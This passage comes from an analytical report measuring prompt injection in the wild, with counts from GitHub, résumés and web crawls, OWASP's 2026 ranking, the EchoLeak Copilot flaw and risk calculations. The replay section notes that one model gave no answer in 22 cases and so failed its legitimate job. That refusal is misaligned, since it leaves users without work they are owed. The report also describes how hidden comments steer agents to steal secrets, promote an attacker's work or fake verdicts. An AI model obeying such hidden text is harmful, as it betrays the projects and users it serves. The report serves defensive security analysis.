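The researchers first searched one month of data for known phrases. Of 123 candidates, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. So they searched instead for hidden comments in the text's markup, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. About 4.9 million items contained such comments. The researchers used two language models to narrow these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from the project's own template for new issues or pull requests,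 which GitHub copies into each one. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or 16 per million items searched.

Only 43 of the 2,281 are attacks. The other uses are mostly ordinary project management:

| Use of the hidden text | Items | Typical author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating the project's own agents | 1,519 | People who run the project |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 | Project members and contributors |
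| Restricting or identifying contributors' agents | 345 | Project members and contributors |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | Outsiders |

The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. Without that manual review, the published number of attacks would have been more than 20 times too high. Résumés may be easier to classify, but Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of their flags by hand.

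Of the 43 attacks, 19 try to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 try to make the agent do the attacker a favour, and eight try to fake the agent's verdict on an issue or a code change. Eleven of the 16 favour attacks came from one account, which posted the same bait in 11 of its own projects to make visiting agents promote its work. Nearly all the other attackers had no connection with the project they targeted.

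The attackers chose their targets. In 19 cases the project belonged to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and in nine the injected text named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow. The attackers' accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, so they weren't throwaways. Some may belong to security researchers, because six attacks send data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw is real.

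Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five current models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed eight (19%), and the other four models followed none. Part of that resistance came from Claude Opus 5.5 giving no answer at all in 22 cases, which meant it didn't do its legitimate job either. When they removed the hidden comments, no attack worked on any model. They ran each attack only once on each model, and the real agents may use older models.

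This count would not include an attack in plain view. The researchers also checked the introductory README files of the two million most popular projects and found attacks in four, two of which were renamed copies of the other two.

### Why the counts differ by a factor of thousands

The last column below gives the chance that a program reading 1,000 random items would find the text in question in at least one of them. These figures are calculated from the published counts.

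| Text found | Per million items | Chance in 1,000 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages with injected text (Common Crawl only) | 8 | 0.8% |
| Résumés with any hidden text | 10,300 | Nearly 100% |
| Résumés with hidden instructions | 700 | 51% |
| GitHub items with hidden text for an AI agent | 16 | 1.6% |
| GitHub items that attack an agent | 0.3 | 0.03% |

Job applicants have a clear reason to hide instructions in the files they submit. They know that an employer will process the file and that software may well read it first, and they gain personally if the trick works. The author of a random web page has no such reader in mind. An average for a whole platform is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular application will receive hidden instructions. A screening program used by a large employer will receive them routinely, while a program that summarises news articles may never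 receive any.

The averages are also poor guides for prominent targets. Four of the 43 GitHub attacks hit the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, between March and August 2026. At the average rate, a project would need about 13 million items to receive four attacks.

### Few recorded incidents, and first place on OWASP's list

The software-security project OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. Its 2026 edition, published in August, ranks prompt injection first. OWASP based earlier editions on practitioners' judgment, but for this one it also used records of incidents.

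According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incidents alone.

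OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) states that the low count means the defences are working, but the count would also be low if few people had attacked, or if attacks had succeeded without anyone noticing. Classification could also lower the count, since an injection that leaks customer data might be recorded as disclosure of sensitive information, which ranks second.

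EchoLeak, one of the better-documented cases, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that this attack worked in a widely used product, but it isn't a recorded case of data theft.

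### Low risk, or poor records and early days

The simplest reading of the short record is that the risk is low so far. Most injected text on the web is not meant for theft. SecurityWeek reports that Google also scanned Common Crawl for injections and found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to deter AI agents and some malicious attacks. Google saw few advanced attacks, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. On GitHub, leaving out the 11 bait issues, the complete record for June to September 2026 contains four, five, eight and four attacks per month. These counts show no sign of growth, although the number of new items rose by 55%.

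Alternatively, the records may be poor and attackers may have barely started. A successful injection can look like an ordinary mistake. If a hidden line in a résumé gets a weak candidate an interview, the employer has no reason to suspect an attack or report one. The hireEZ collection had about 2,000 résumés with hidden text, and probably none of them appears in a vulnerability database.

The counts also mostly cover public places. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) lists documents and emails among the places where attackers can hide instructions. No comparable count exists for either, although EchoLeak used email. Google thinks attackers have not yet used published research at scale, but it reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

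Indiscriminate attacks on the public web seem to pose little risk, since two large searches found little that could do serious damage. The case for low risk is much weaker for private channels and for quiet manipulation of a score or summary, because few people have looked there and successful attacks leave little trace. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how many injections their filters catch in email and uploaded documents. If OWASP is right that defences explain the low count, those numbers should be large.

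### From a rate per prompt to a rate per project

A project with several prompts has several chances to contain a weak one. PromptSet has about three unique prompts per project. If each prompt is weak with probability $p$, independently of the others, a project with $n$ prompts has at least one weak prompt with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With the published rate of 10.75%, which describes GPT-4o and a sample with too many placeholders, three prompts give

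$$1 - 0.8925^3 \approx 28.9\%.$$

So about 29% of projects would have a weak prompt. The two more plausible rates for the whole collection, 6.5% and 4.2%, would give 18% and 12%.

The prompts in a project are probably not independent, because the same developer usually writes them all, often by copying one and changing a few words, and the same model usually runs them. PromptSet also splits some prompts into pieces and counts each piece separately. If either all or none of the prompts in each project were weak, 10.75% of projects would have a weak prompt. If that were true of half the projects and the prompts in the other half were independent, the share would be about 20%.

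Using the average number of prompts also inflates the result, because projects differ in size. If nine in ten projects had one prompt and the tenth had 21, the average would still be three, but only about 19% of projects would have a weak prompt, even if weaknesses occurred independently across prompts.

There is one error in the other direction, because a prompt that ten projects share counts only once among the unique prompts. The true average is therefore above three prompts per project. Counting repeats, PromptSet had almost six. The 29% is a reasonable order of magnitude for open-source projects tested with GPT-4o, but the true figure could easily be half that.

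If thousands of applications use the same template or model, one new attack may work on all of them at once, so the average rate could stay low for years and then jump in a week.

### Why the number of weak prompts matters less than what they can reach

Suppose an application reads $N$ outside texts a year, a share $h$ of them is hostile, each hostile text succeeds with probability $s$, and a success costs $L$ on average. The expected loss is then

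$$N \times h \times s \times L.$$

The weakness of the prompts affects only $s$. An application with ten weak prompts that never reads a stranger's text has no expected loss from indirect injection. Exposure varies even among shops with the same chatbot plugin. Kaya and colleagues audited 100 chatbots and could confirm that customers' reviews reached the chatbot in only 13 cases.

The loss $L$ can vary far more than $s$. At the hireEZ rate, a program that screens 10,000 résumés a year would see about seven with hidden instructions. If one in ten of those worked, the employer would wrongly advance a candidate in most years, and an interviewer would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

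An agent that labels new issues for a popular coding tool may meet an attack only a few times a year, and its model may resist nearly all of them. But if the agent holds a credential that can change the project's code, one successful attack could put malicious software on the computers of everyone who installs the next version. The agent doesn't need that credential to label issues, and removing it would help the project much more than halving the number of weak prompts.

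Access to sensitive data affects risk in the same way. The flaw in Copilot was serious because the assistant could both read a company's internal documents and send information out. The same attack can succeed against a chatbot that has access only to a shop's opening hours without revealing anything of value.

OWASP's main advice follows this logic, telling developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. In its 2026 list, OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs. Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data both supported the move.

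Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limits. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps, and that better feedback would do more than extra controls. He has a point about agents that maintain software, since they can't do much without permission to change it. His argument is less convincing for the agents in the GitHub study that only sort issues, since they can do that job without holding a password that an attacker could steal.
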